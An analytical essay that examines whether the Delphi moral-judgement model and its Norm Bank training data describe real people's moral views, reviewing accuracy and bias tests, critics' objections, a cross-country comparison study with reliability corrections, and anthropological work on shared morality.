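Delphi is good at reproducing labels from its sources, but when all three classes are counted separately, it differs from those labels on about one act in five. For the second measure, the developers merged "good" with "discretionary" because the boundary between them is vague. Eating apples, in their example, is perhaps good but hardly a moral achievement. Merging the classes is reasonable for testing whether the model can recognise wrongdoing. However, a description of morality should also distinguish what people praise from what they merely allow, and the model is much less accurate at that.

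Plausibility is usually an easier standard than agreement with the recorded labels. When GPT-3 was given 30 examples, its written answers about acts leaned the same way as the labels 78.8 percent of the time, but new workers found 83.9 percent of them plausible. Delphi showed the reverse, with 94.6 percent leaning the same way as the labels and 91.2 percent judged plausible. The plausibility figures come from a sample of about a thousand items, so Delphi's three-point gap is weak evidence, but it may mean that the new workers found some of the recorded labels implausible.

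The 60.2 percent that the developers report for GPT-3 averages two label-matching scores (52.3 and 68.1), so it isn't comparable with Delphi's 92.8 percent, which measures plausibility. Given 30 examples, GPT-3 scored 82.8 percent on the plausibility measure, so ten points is a fairer estimate of Delphi's lead. The journal article also reports 79.4 percent for GPT-3.5 and 79.5 percent for GPT-4, both without examples. These GPT models, all now several generations old, weren't trained as Delphi was in the conventions of the Norm Bank, such as when to call an act discretionary, so some of the gap probably reflects those conventions rather than a difference in moral knowledge.

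Jiang and colleagues did not collect the evaluators' age, gender or other characteristics, because comparing groups was outside the scope of the study. The evaluators' ratings show that answers from one group of crowd workers seem acceptable to another, but the two groups may have been very similar.

### Changing one detail at a time

The developers also wrote 259 situations by starting with a simple act and adding or altering details. One is mowing the lawn late at night, and another version adds that you live in the middle of nowhere. This is close to the considerations test, since it shows whether Delphi's verdict changes when people's would. Delphi's accuracy was 88.7 percent. Jiang and colleagues report a lead of 16.1 points over GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given 30 examples. GPT-3 did better with only three examples, which reduces the lead to 13.3 points.

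The journal article reports that whenever a new detail in the same situations moved the participants' judgement, Delphi's prediction moved in the same direction. When the size of the change also had to match, agreement was 74.5 percent. This is the best evidence that Delphi tracks some of the things people care about. However, the researchers who built the model also wrote the situations, and most of their examples add a familiar excuse or aggravation, such as being ill when you skip work or being drunk when you drive a friend to the airport.

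Delphi did worse on less familiar combinations. It called performing genocide "okay" "if it creates jobs". It called torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but "okay" if others don't see it. Practising the drums was okay at noon and at 12:15, but rude at 12:30. Delphi judged that killing a bear or a cute bear was wrong, but misjudged killing an ugly bear. Jiang and colleagues suggest that innocent phrases that usually accompany good acts can flip the verdict on a terrible one. These are isolated examples, and the developers do not report how common such errors are. But the errors are plainly false as predictions of human judgement, since hardly any group of people would call genocide okay because it creates jobs.

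### Errors by whose standard?

Delphi's failures on a test for social bias are harder to interpret. The developers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3 percent of them, or about 105. The failure rate was 6.1 percent for groups defined by wealth or class and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the developers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent.

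Jiang and colleagues counted every disagreement with the declaration as evidence of bias. They acknowledge that this standard is normative, and they did not ask any people to judge the same statements. If some of the annotators would deny that homeless people have a certain right, a model that denies it describes those annotators correctly. The wording is also ambiguous, because "have the right" can mean that people ought to have something or that the law where they live grants it. A person who rejects the statement about North Koreans may be thinking of North Korean law. Disagreements fell sharply after the developers added "should", which suggests that this ambiguity accounts for many of them. The 1.3 percent is relevant to using Delphi as a moral guide, but it doesn't measure how well Delphi describes people's moral judgements.

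Delphi's other failure was to label eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka "normal", although many people there consider it unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a lack of cultural awareness. It counts against the claim about humanity, but it may not count against the claim they made in 2025, because American participants who had never heard of the custom might well have given the same answer. Their evidence about India was an online etiquette guide, and a proper test would need answers from both Indians and Americans.

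### Is a model that issues judgements normative?

Talat and colleagues object both to using Delphi as a moral guide and to calling it a description. Their most discussed argument, which combines the two objections, is that a model that issues moral judgements is bound to be normative. They argue that a moral judgement ranks possible states of the world by how desirable they are, so a system that generates such judgements creates and reinforces norms whatever its makers intend. Opinion researchers measure what people think, whereas Delphi's developers built a system that gives users verdicts on what is wrong.

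Jiang and colleagues replied by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981. The survey reports moral opinions without aiming to promote them, and they say Delphi's outputs can be read the same way. They add that getting from "most people think this" to "everyone should think this" would take a further argument, which they don't offer.

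The reply is right about what the output means. A lawyer might use a model to predict how a particular juror will vote, and the output "guilty" would only be a forecast of that vote. A researcher can read Delphi's "it's wrong" in the same way. The comparison with the survey is less apt in another respect, because the survey reports what share of people in a given country holds each opinion, whereas Delphi gives a single verdict without indicating whose it is. The developers could fix that by having it output something like "about 70 percent of our annotators would call this wrong", if they had the data to support the number.

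Delphi could plausibly reinforce norms by influencing the people who use it. By mid-2022 the public had sent more than four million queries to the online demonstration, and some of those people presumably wanted advice, despite a warning not to use it for that. Neither the developers nor their critics measured whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Surveys carry the same risk, because people are more likely to think they should avoid something if they believe that most others avoid it, a finding the developers themselves cite. The risk would be a reason to take care in publishing a description of moral judgements, but it doesn't make the description false.

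Talat and colleagues have a stronger argument when they criticise what the developers did. In 2021 the developers highlighted the outputs that three of them considered approximately correct. Researchers describing other people's morality have no reason to grade the results by their own. Talat and colleagues also point out that the developers spoke of a "moral textbook" for machines and suggested that Delphi could reason about equity and inclusion. Later the developers used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-generated stories, and three of them worked with other researchers on using it to steer agents in text games away from harmful acts. Anyone who uses a description in this way has made the normative decision that the system should follow what these annotators approve of, and that decision needs a justification that Delphi's accuracy cannot provide.

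### Averages and moral truth

Talat and colleagues also argue that the average opinion is no guide to right and wrong. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was close to the true weight. A scale could confirm this, but there is no similar check for moral questions. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn the prejudice. Some once-respectable opinions, including the defence of slavery, now seem appalling because people argued against them. Returning the majority's answer adds nothing to such arguments, and users who dislike the answer have nobody to argue with. The workers who supplied the labels had no say in how the developers would use them, and the model cannot be responsible for anything.

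Jiang and colleagues answered with an example much like the ox. One person's guess at the number of marbles in a jar may be far off, but the average of many guesses is usually better. If there are objective moral truths, averaging many judgements might likewise bring us closer to them. This works only if people's errors point in different directions and cancel out, so asking more people does not remove prejudices that most of the population shares. The developers warn elsewhere that a crowd-trained model picks up the "shared prejudices" of crowd workers.

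So Talat and colleagues have the better argument here, but it doesn't affect whether Delphi describes anyone, because an accurate model of a population that is prejudiced against Roma ought to predict prejudiced judgements. Averages are a problem for a descriptive study because they hide disagreement. When Talat and colleagues objected that a single normative system cannot contain conflicting judgements, the developers replied that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. That may be a good account of moral philosophy, but anyone describing a population has to report its conflicting judgements rather than reconcile them.

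### Objections to the description

Four of their other points concern the description directly. One is that a model can at best mimic the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. The same is true of every survey, and the remedy is to say who answered and when. Delphi doesn't quite reach this limit. For its probabilities to match the results of a poll, the training data would need many people's answers to the same question, but most rules in Social Chemistry 101 had one labeller. The model can still learn something about disagreement when workers give different labels to similar acts, but it can't tell whether the workers disagreed or the acts differed. The limit may also be too strict, because Delphi could match the judgements of people elsewhere if they happen to agree with the annotators, though nothing in its training guarantees this.

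A model of moral judgement needs a good sample of situations as well as of people. Talat and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could tell whether a sample represents all the situations that call for moral judgement. There is no complete list of such situations to sample from. For most purposes, it would be enough to ask people to record the moral questions they meet in a week and compare these with the dataset. The Norm Bank depends heavily on Reddit, where people post about quarrels with partners, relatives and roommates. Held-out accuracy on such items is weak evidence of how well the model would predict judgements on euthanasia or taxation.

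Talat and colleagues also object that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both if you are pregnant and if you're Mormon. The first is medical advice. Talat and colleagues want to set the second aside as a religious rule, but this seems hasty, because many believers consider religious rules part of morality, and a descriptive study should let them decide that. The more serious problem is that we can't tell whose judgement the output predicts. Mormons may think the act is wrong, while the average crowd worker may only think that Mormons ought to keep their own rules, or may be reporting what the rule is. A researcher would have to ask about each of these separately.

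Last, in the 2022 version of their critique, Talat and colleagues demand that anyone who offers a new tool for describing people's moral views check it against established ones, such as surveys, ethnographies and experiments. This is their most useful point about description, because it specifies what evidence would change their minds. Delphi's developers compared it with crowd workers' labels and ratings, other language models and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They mention the World Values Survey only as an analogy and don't compare Delphi's answers with its results.

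### The appeal to Rawls and to shared morality

Delphi's developers defend their method partly by presenting it as Rawls's plan carried out on a scale he could not have managed in 1951. His procedure requires selecting competent and impartial judges, which they did not do. They also cite experiments in which philosophical intuitions varied surprisingly little between demographic groups, as well as critics who dispute this finding. If the finding holds for moral judgements, it would support their method much more than the appeal to Rawls does, because the make-up of the annotator pool would matter less.

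Jiang and colleagues make a similar argument about cultures. They cite work in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between the moral systems of different societies, and conclude that it may be possible to teach AI systems some moral universals. But that evidence concerns broad matters such as the prohibition of homicide, while the Norm Bank is largely about phone calls, parties and roommates, where one would expect customs to differ most. The evidence therefore doesn't show that American annotators can speak for people in other societies about when it is rude to ignore a call.

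The developers also concede that the Norm Bank represents "a limited slice" of people, that future datasets should draw on views from around the world, and that morality differs between societies and changes over time. These concessions answer most of the objections to the description, but only by giving up the wider claims.

### Does correcting for bias spoil the description?

The developers included Social Bias Frames to reduce racism and sexism in the model's answers, and they later trained an improved version, Delphi+, with more data about social groups. A critic could say that Delphi therefore describes what the developers would like people's morality to be, rather than what it is.

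For Delphi+, the developers picked 78,131 queries that the public had typed into the demonstration. About 13,000 were about gender, 16,000 about race and 30,000 about other identities, with some overlap. At least three workers saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The developers kept corrections that differed, so this part of the data does preserve some disagreement. After this training, the model's failure rate on the human-rights statements fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percent, while its accuracy on the Norm Bank stayed about the same.

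Choosing which questions to ask doesn't by itself distort a description. A pollster who suspects that a survey has too few questions about race can add more and learn more about public opinion. The answers in Delphi+ still came from workers, but the workers saw Delphi's answers first and corrected them. This is more worrying, because people tend to accept an answer they are shown unless it seems clearly wrong. The corrections probably understate how far the workers' own judgements differed from Delphi's.

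Social Bias Frames is a more doubtful case because the developers turned its ratings of offensiveness into moral verdicts. It supplies less than 2 percent of the Norm Bank, so its effect on overall accuracy is bound to be small, but it may have a large effect on Delphi's answers to questions about race and gender, which few other entries cover.

Whether the corrections made Delphi a better or worse description of its annotators depends on whether the annotators shared its original errors. Correcting Delphi's denial that poor people may own property made the description more accurate if hardly any annotator would deny this, but hid something true about the annotators if many would. Asking a sample of Americans about the 105 or so statements that Delphi got wrong could show which is the case. The developers counted a drop in disagreement with the Universal Declaration as an improvement, but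 disagreement would drop in either case.

Another of their experiments shows that adding principles can even improve a description. For the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid system that combines Delphi's verdicts on an act, on its parts and on paraphrases of it with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing and causing pain. The system identifies conflicts among these, discards the verdicts that fit badly with the rest, and takes a majority vote of what remains. Measured against crowd workers' judgements, it was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult queries from the public, but 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. So the rules helped to predict what people think about unusual questions, the ones about genocide and the greater good, presumably because people were applying similar rules.

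### Giving Delphi a morality questionnaire

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir partly carried out the kind of check that Talat and colleagues had asked for. They gave Delphi questions from standardised morality questionnaires. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires to find out which broad principles a person relies on, so they can reveal patterns that accuracy on single acts does not. Delphi's answers showed some inconsistencies, but overall they tended to reflect the moral principles associated with the annotators' demographic groups.

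This is useful evidence for the pool claim because it comes from outside the Norm Bank and from researchers who had no part in building the model. It is also what we would expect if the make-up of the pool matters. If Delphi had learned a morality common to all people, its answers should not have leaned towards the principles of one group of Americans, unless that group is typical of everyone else.

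## Asking people in 87 countries to judge the same items

The most direct way to find out whose judgements a dataset matches is to show its items to people from many backgrounds and compare their answers with the recorded labels. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) did this in *NLPositionality* with items from Social Chemistry 101, and also compared the answers with the verdicts of Delphi and GPT-4. They concluded that the dataset and both models match the judgements of young, white, college-educated people from English-speaking countries most closely. The study had 1,096 participants from 87 countries across this experiment and a parallel one on hate speech. For the moral items, 612 people gave 11,294 judgements.

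### The volunteers and the items

The participants were visitors to LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments without pay, mostly to learn something about themselves. The experiment was called "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" Each participant rated 25 situations on a five-point scale from "It's very bad" to "It's very good". The instructions asked what they thought "from an ethical perspective". These ratings pass the elicitation test much better than the original labels do, because the labellers had to record the judgement expressed in somebody else's rule. The ratings also provide some of the evidence the dataset lacked about whether those rules match what other people think.

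Santy and colleagues chose 300 items for which the original labellers had guessed that about half of people would agree with the rule, and balanced them across types of moral concern, such as fairness and loyalty. Such divisive rules are a reasonable place to look for differences between groups, but they are rare in Social Chemistry 101, so the results may not hold for the whole dataset. The items may also understate how much countries differ, because the original labellers were all Americans. An act that nearly all Americans find harmless and many Indonesians find insulting would not have been selected.

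Santy and colleagues averaged each group's answers to each item and computed Pearson's *r* between these averages and the dataset's labels or a model's output. They assigned each participant to the country where they had lived longest, and grouped countries into the cultural regions of the World Values Survey.

| Region | Judgements | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
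| Confucian (East Asia) | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

A correlation of 0.76 is high for deliberately divisive items, and it suggests that the rules 137 workers wrote resemble what other people in English-speaking countries think, at least on average. Volunteers from East Asia matched the dataset better than those from Protestant Europe, so the ranking of the other regions doesn't simply separate the West from the rest.

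GPT-4 matched the English-speaking volunteers better than Delphi did, although GPT-4 was a general-purpose model given no examples and Delphi had been trained on the dataset that supplied the items. By this measure, training on a large set of crowd judgements gave Delphi no advantage over GPT-4 in describing people who hadn't contributed to that set.

The dataset's correlations also varied by gender, education and ethnicity. They were 0.74 for women, 0.73 for men and 0.60 for non-binary people. The correlation was 0.74 for participants with a college education and 0.56 for those who had not gone to high school. Only participants in the United States were asked about ethnicity, and the correlation was 0.73 for white participants and 0.61 for Black participants.

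### Small groups get lower correlations

Nearly three quarters of the judgements came from people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries. An average of two answers has much more random error than an average of 28, and that error pulls *r* towards zero. A group can therefore seem to disagree with the dataset just because few of its members took part.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this, in two steps. The first estimates the reliability of an average from the agreement between single raters. If α is that agreement and *k* people rate each item, the reliability of their average is

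*R* = *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested it on ratings of how similar two words are. A single rating had a reliability of 0.57, and an average of 13 ratings had a reliability of 0.94. The formula predicted this increase well from only two ratings per item.

The second step, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of *R*. The result estimates what the correlation would be if the group's averages contained no random error.

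The correction shrinks some gaps between groups and leaves others unchanged. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) compared how people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the emotions in videos of faces. Raters in Mexico City and Budapest hardly agreed about awe (0.08 on a scale like alpha's), but raters within each city hardly agreed either (0.12). A version of Spearman's correction raised the figure between the cities to 0.69. For contentment, agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but about zero between them. The correction made no real difference there, so raters in the two cities do seem to see contentment differently.

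Applying the correction to the moral judgements requires *k*, the number of judgements per item, which Santy and colleagues do not report. Dividing Latin America's 281 judgements by 300 items gives about one per item. If *k* is one, the correction would raise Latin America's correlation from 0.45 to 0.78, and the gap with English-speaking countries would be entirely due to noise. But the same assumption gives the African-Islamic group a corrected correlation of about 1.2. Wong and colleagues note that Spearman's method can occasionally produce values above 1, but no real correlation can be that high, so the assumption may be wrong.

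The website deliberately gave participants some items that others in their group had already judged, so small groups judged a few items several times each and never saw the rest. Santy and colleagues' *p*-values make it possible to estimate how many items each group judged. A *p*-value here is the probability of getting a correlation that strong by chance, and it depends only on the size of the correlation and the number of items. After undoing their adjustment for making 49 comparisons, one can therefore calculate the number of items from the *p*-value and the correlation. For Latin America it is about 56, or about five judgements per item. As a check, the same method gives 24 items for participants over 80, who made exactly 24 judgements.

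The calculation below is illustrative. The item counts are inferred in this way, and the corrected values are not Santy and colleagues' own.

| Group | α | Items judged | Judgements per item | Reported *r* with dataset | Corrected *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 0.51 | about 300 | 28 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Latin America | 0.33 | 56 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| African-Islamic countries | 0.20 | 64 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
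| Native English speakers | 0.51 | about 300 | 24 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Other native languages | 0.40 | 245 | 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| White, in the US | 0.55 | 295 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Black, in the US | 0.52 | 240 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The gap between Black and white Americans shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02. Santy and colleagues list Black people among the populations that the dataset and models match least well, but for Social Chemistry most of that gap probably comes from having only two judgements per item. The gap between native and non-native English speakers shrinks only from 0.14 to 0.10, and the non-native group is fairly large, so this gap is probably real.

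The Latin American gap also remains, at 0.24, but it is much less certain. With only 56 items, the 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected value runs from about 0.25 to 0.76, almost up to the English-speaking figure. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty about who took part. Each person could give up to 25 judgements, so the 281 judgements could have come from as few as a dozen people.

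The correction removes most of the African-Islamic gap, but it is hard to interpret for this region, which includes Indonesia, Nigeria, Albania and Saudi Arabia. If people there agree so little because their societies differ, the low alpha is not random error, and the regional average doesn't describe any one of these societies.

The calculation relies on several other assumptions:

- The members of a group are interchangeable and their errors are independent. In fact each person judged many items, so one unusually strict participant affects many of them.
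- Alpha works in the formula. Wong and Paritosh explain that mathematicians have proved the formula only for a related measure, the intraclass correlation.
- The items a small group judged are typical of all 300. If Latin Americans happened to get items that are all about equally bad, their correlation would be low for that reason alone.

The dataset's labels contain random error too, because most rules were labelled by only one person. Correcting for this error would raise every figure in the last column by about the same proportion.

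### Why Delphi could match another country better than its own

Delphi's judgements had a correlation of 0.72 with those of Baltic volunteers and 0.61 with those of volunteers from English-speaking countries, even though its annotators were Americans. The difference could easily be due to chance. The Baltic group gave 140 judgements on about 41 items, possibly from six to eight people, and the 95 percent interval for its correlation runs from 0.53 to 0.84. When Santy and colleagues grouped participants by where they lived at the time, instead of where they had lived longest, both correlations were 0.65.

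The more reliable observation is that Delphi shows little bias towards any region. Its correlations with six of the nine regions, including the English-speaking one, lie between 0.57 and 0.61, while the dataset's correlations with the same six range from 0.56 to 0.76. Some step between the labels and the model evidently weakened the link with the annotators' own country.

One likely reason is that Delphi makes mistakes that have nothing to do with culture. When an innocent phrase misleads it, its verdict moves away from what people think in both Ohio and Latvia. Such errors lower every correlation, especially where the labels matched people's judgements best. Delphi may also have picked up moral associations from the web text used to train its original language model.

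People also differ in ways other than country. Latvians who take an English-language test about AI in their free time are likely to be educated and often online. They may resemble American crowd workers more than many of the English-speaking volunteers do, some of whom were schoolchildren. More than a third of the judgements with a recorded age came from people aged 10 to 20.

The nationality of the annotators doesn't reliably indicate whose moral judgements a model describes. Delphi's developers were right to limit their claim to US participants, because nothing in its training supports a broader one. But these results give little reason to think that Delphi describes Americans better than it describes most other people who volunteer for such studies.

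### Differences that correlations miss

Pearson's *r* doesn't depend on the overall level of ratings, so a region whose volunteers rated every act one point worse than Americans did would match the dataset just as well as the Americans. The published correlations therefore can't show whether any group was stricter overall, though reporting each group's average rating would have. Santy and colleagues' examples show that severity does vary on single items. On a scale from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), women rated "telling a woman what to do" at −1.33 on average, and men rated it at −0.38.

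Averages also hide disagreement within a group, which is a problem for the spread test. Non-binary participants gave the same item an average rating of −0.33, with a variance of 4.33, and Santy and colleagues list the group's verdict as "It's okay". Three people answering "very bad", "bad" and "very good" would produce those figures. If that is what happened, nobody in the group answered "It's okay".

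After each answer, participants saw how the AI and other people from their country had responded. This may have taught them how others used the scale, which would tend to make their later answers closer to both those of their compatriots and the AI's.

The participants are not a representative sample of any country, as Santy and colleagues acknowledge. They needed internet access, enough English to follow the items, and some interest in comparing themselves with a machine. Mexicans who meet those conditions probably have more in common with Americans than other Mexicans do, so the true differences between countries are probably larger than the measured ones. The English text may have exaggerated the differences, because the items are terse and a reader who misses a nuance will give an answer that looks like moral disagreement. This could account for some of the gap between native and non-native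 speakers. Asking the same people in English and in their native language would help to separate misreading from moral disagreement.

The choice of situations also limits what the study can show. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) reports that 62,000 of the dataset's 104,000 situations came from the two Reddit forums, 30,000 from ROCStories and 12,000 from Dear Abby. Everyone in the study therefore judged situations that people writing in English, probably most of them Americans, had thought worth describing. A Nigerian participant could disagree with the dataset about these situations but could not bring up an obligation to kin that it leaves out. Even a perfect correlation in every region would show only that people agree about the situations on this list.

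### Later studies

Later researchers have changed the measure, the task or the way of recruiting people, and each change addresses a different weakness.

Galarnyk and colleagues measured distance instead of correlation. They asked 11 language models to guess how many people would agree with each of the 400 Social Chemistry rules that had 50 raters. For each demographic group, they counted the steps (0 to 4) between the model's answer and the group's most common answer. Unlike *r*, this measure reflects answers that are consistently too high or too low. Nine of the models were closest to raters aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three to those earning under $30,000.

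This agrees with Santy and colleagues about youth, but the new measure is still affected by small groups. Only eleven raters were aged 50 or over, so one different answer could easily change that group's most common answer. The models' answers also depended on how Galarnyk and colleagues laid out the question. Adding descriptions of the options raised the average distance of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.77 to 2.56 on the rules from r/confessions. The models were also still guessing public opinion rather than judging the acts themselves.

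*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) followed up on the hate-speech half of the study. It combined that data with four other datasets of offensive language, for about 219,000 labels in all, and compared them with the answers of two newer models. Most of the demographic gaps were not consistent across the datasets. The models agreed more with women in four datasets and more with men in the fifth, and the strong match with Asian Americans that Santy and colleagues had found did not recur consistently. The only gap that appeared in every dataset was that the models agreed more with white annotators than with Black annotators.

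White annotators greatly outnumbered Black ones in most of these datasets, so part of that gap may again come from noisier averages. But Alipour and colleagues also analysed single labels, which avoids the problem, and still found a slightly lower match for Black annotators. Gender and ethnicity together explained almost none of the variation in whether a model and a person gave the same label (a pseudo-*R*² of 0.015, where 0 means no improvement over ignoring them). Adding three other factors raised this to 0.213: how much people disagreed about the text, how readily the annotator called things offensive, and how close the annotator was to the average of their own group. However, the researchers calculated all three from the labels they were trying to explain, which makes the increase less impressive.

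A better remedy for small groups is to recruit enough people from each region. *D3CODE* (2024) describes a sample of 4,309 people in 21 countries, with between 516 and 554 in each of eight regions. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) reports that each participant rated 40 texts on a five-point scale. It compares the regions' ratings pair by pair, which can reveal the differences in severity that *r* misses. The participants judged whether online comments were offensive, not whether acts were wrong, but existing methods would be enough to collect judgements of the 300 moral items from a sample like this one.

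Recruitment alone would not solve the language problem. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) introduces UniMoral, a collection of moral scenarios that people judged in six languages, along with questionnaires about their moral and cultural values. Only three annotators reviewed each scenario. If they agree about as much as the non-native speakers in Santy and colleagues' study (an alpha of 0.40), the average of their three judgements has a reliability of only 0.67. That may be enough to compare languages across hundreds of scenarios, but it is too low to show what speakers of a language think about any one scenario.

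## How much moral judgement differs between societies

The volunteers in the 87-country study probably differ less from one another than their countries do. More direct comparisons by psychologists and anthropologists suggest that people in very different societies approve of many of the same things and draw many of the same distinctions, but give them different weights, which determine their judgements in hard cases.

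### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Some of the best evidence that societies share some moral judgements comes from anthropologists' written records. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used these records to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living and working together. The theory predicts that people in every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property.

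"Is It Good to Cooperate?" (2019) examines 3,460 paragraphs about right and wrong from ethnographies of a standard sample of 60 societies in six regions. It codes whether each paragraph presents any of seven behaviours as morally good or bad: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. This gave 962 observations, and 961 of them presented the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where one ethnographer reported that people admire open stealing because it shows that the thief isn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk approve of respecting property.

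The records have many gaps. Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies and of helping kin in 47, but approval of dividing disputed resources in only nine. Across all seven behaviours and 60 societies, they found approval in 264 of 420 possible cases, or 63 percent. For the other 156, they have no evidence either way. They reasonably suspect that the ethnographers didn't write about these matters, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed approval of more of the seven behaviours.

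The coding rules also made approval easy to find, because they counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as evidence that people thought the behaviour good. Under the theory, people can still condemn a cooperative act when it gets in the way of a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other to rob a bank. So the finding is about each behaviour taken by itself, when it doesn't conflict with anything important.

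Most moral questions involve a conflict between values. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held each value or how they settled such conflicts. Their impression was that societies differed in whether family came before group, and that keeping the peace sometimes took priority over the duty to take revenge. In a comment published with the article, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both presumably approved of family loyalty and disapproved of theft, but a model that had learned only those two facts could not predict whether either of them would want the son to report his father.

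This limits what a developer can conclude from such evidence, which Delphi's makers cited as a reason to think machines could learn moral universals. A model trained on Americans' moral judgements would probably be right that people in all 60 societies think well of helping a brother, but it might be wrong about whether they would lie to the police for him.

The seven behaviours also leave out much of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in another of the published comments, points out that people everywhere care about what happens to the dead and about sex, and he doubts that cooperation explains why. Curry and colleagues accept that they have not yet shown that the theory covers sexual morality. Their survey therefore provides little evidence of how far societies agree on such matters.

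### Moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail has argued that people in different societies also share a way of arriving at moral judgements, which he compares to grammar. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence they have never heard before is ungrammatical, although few can state the rule it breaks. From this, the linguist Noam Chomsky inferred that speakers know rules unconsciously. He also argued that children hear too little speech to work out all the rules themselves, so part of the system must be innate.

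Mikhail makes the same two arguments about morality. People quickly judge dilemmas they have never seen before, and often can't give a principle that explains their answers, so they must be using rules they are not aware of. Children come to make these judgements without anyone teaching them the rules, so part of the system is probably innate. On his account, the mind first works out what a person was trying to achieve, what they used as a means, and what they merely foresaw as a side effect. It then applies rules to this analysis. One rule bans battery, which is intentionally striking someone without their consent. Another allows a person to cause some harms as a side effect of achieving a greater good, but not as a means to it.

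If the analogy holds, researchers could learn about the shared faculty from a few populations. Linguists can conclude that humans have a capacity for language without recording every language. Similarly, if Americans and people in several unrelated societies all judged harm used as a means more severely than harm as a side effect, researchers could reasonably expect the same elsewhere. The societies would need to be very different, because a distinction found in the United States, Canada and Britain might come from their common history.

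The analogy with language would not let anyone infer the verdicts themselves. English and Japanese speakers may share a capacity for language, but a model trained only on English text won't produce Japanese. A shared moral faculty could likewise lead to different moralities in places where people grow up learning different things. Crowd workers' verdicts reflect both the faculty and what those workers have learned, and training a model on them does not separate the two.

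Societies can disagree about an act even when their members follow the same rule. According to *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn an act less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of it. If people everywhere give weight to what their own authorities think, their judgements will differ when those authorities disagree.

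### Intentions and accidents

Intentions are central to Mikhail's account. Many psychologists have thought that people everywhere judge deliberate wrongs more harshly than accidents, but most of their evidence came from large industrialised societies. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, tested this in ten societies with a standard method. They describe eight as traditional small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two as Western, one urban and one rural. The effect of intentions on moral judgement varied substantially, and in some cases intentions made no difference.

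Medical Xpress (2016) reported that, in the same study, people in every society considered intentions and circumstances, and the two Western societies gave them the most weight. Both summaries can be true if, in some societies, intentions affected judgements of some kinds of act but not others. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the pattern in industrialised societies may reflect fairly recent norms rather than a built-in feature of moral judgement.

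Some researchers doubt the result. A post on the Cognition and Culture blog, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, argues that the study has serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. Fieldwork in Madagascar gives a more specific reason for caution. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) report that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. They found that Malagasy people still understand the role of intention well, even in cases of incest, though an outsider might conclude that intentions don't matter to them. Malagasy people are considering both who is to blame and what such an act would do to their society, and a single rating of how bad the act was could easily mix the two.

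*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere, including Westerners, judge only by actions and outcomes in some contexts, without considering intentions. Societies may therefore differ mainly in how many contexts they do this.

These findings complicate the considerations test, which checks whether a model's verdicts depend on the same features as people's verdicts. If Americans excuse accidents more readily than people in some other societies do, a model that responds to the word "accidentally" as Americans do will be too lenient to match those societies. Passing the test with Americans would therefore be evidence only that the model describes Americans' moral judgement.

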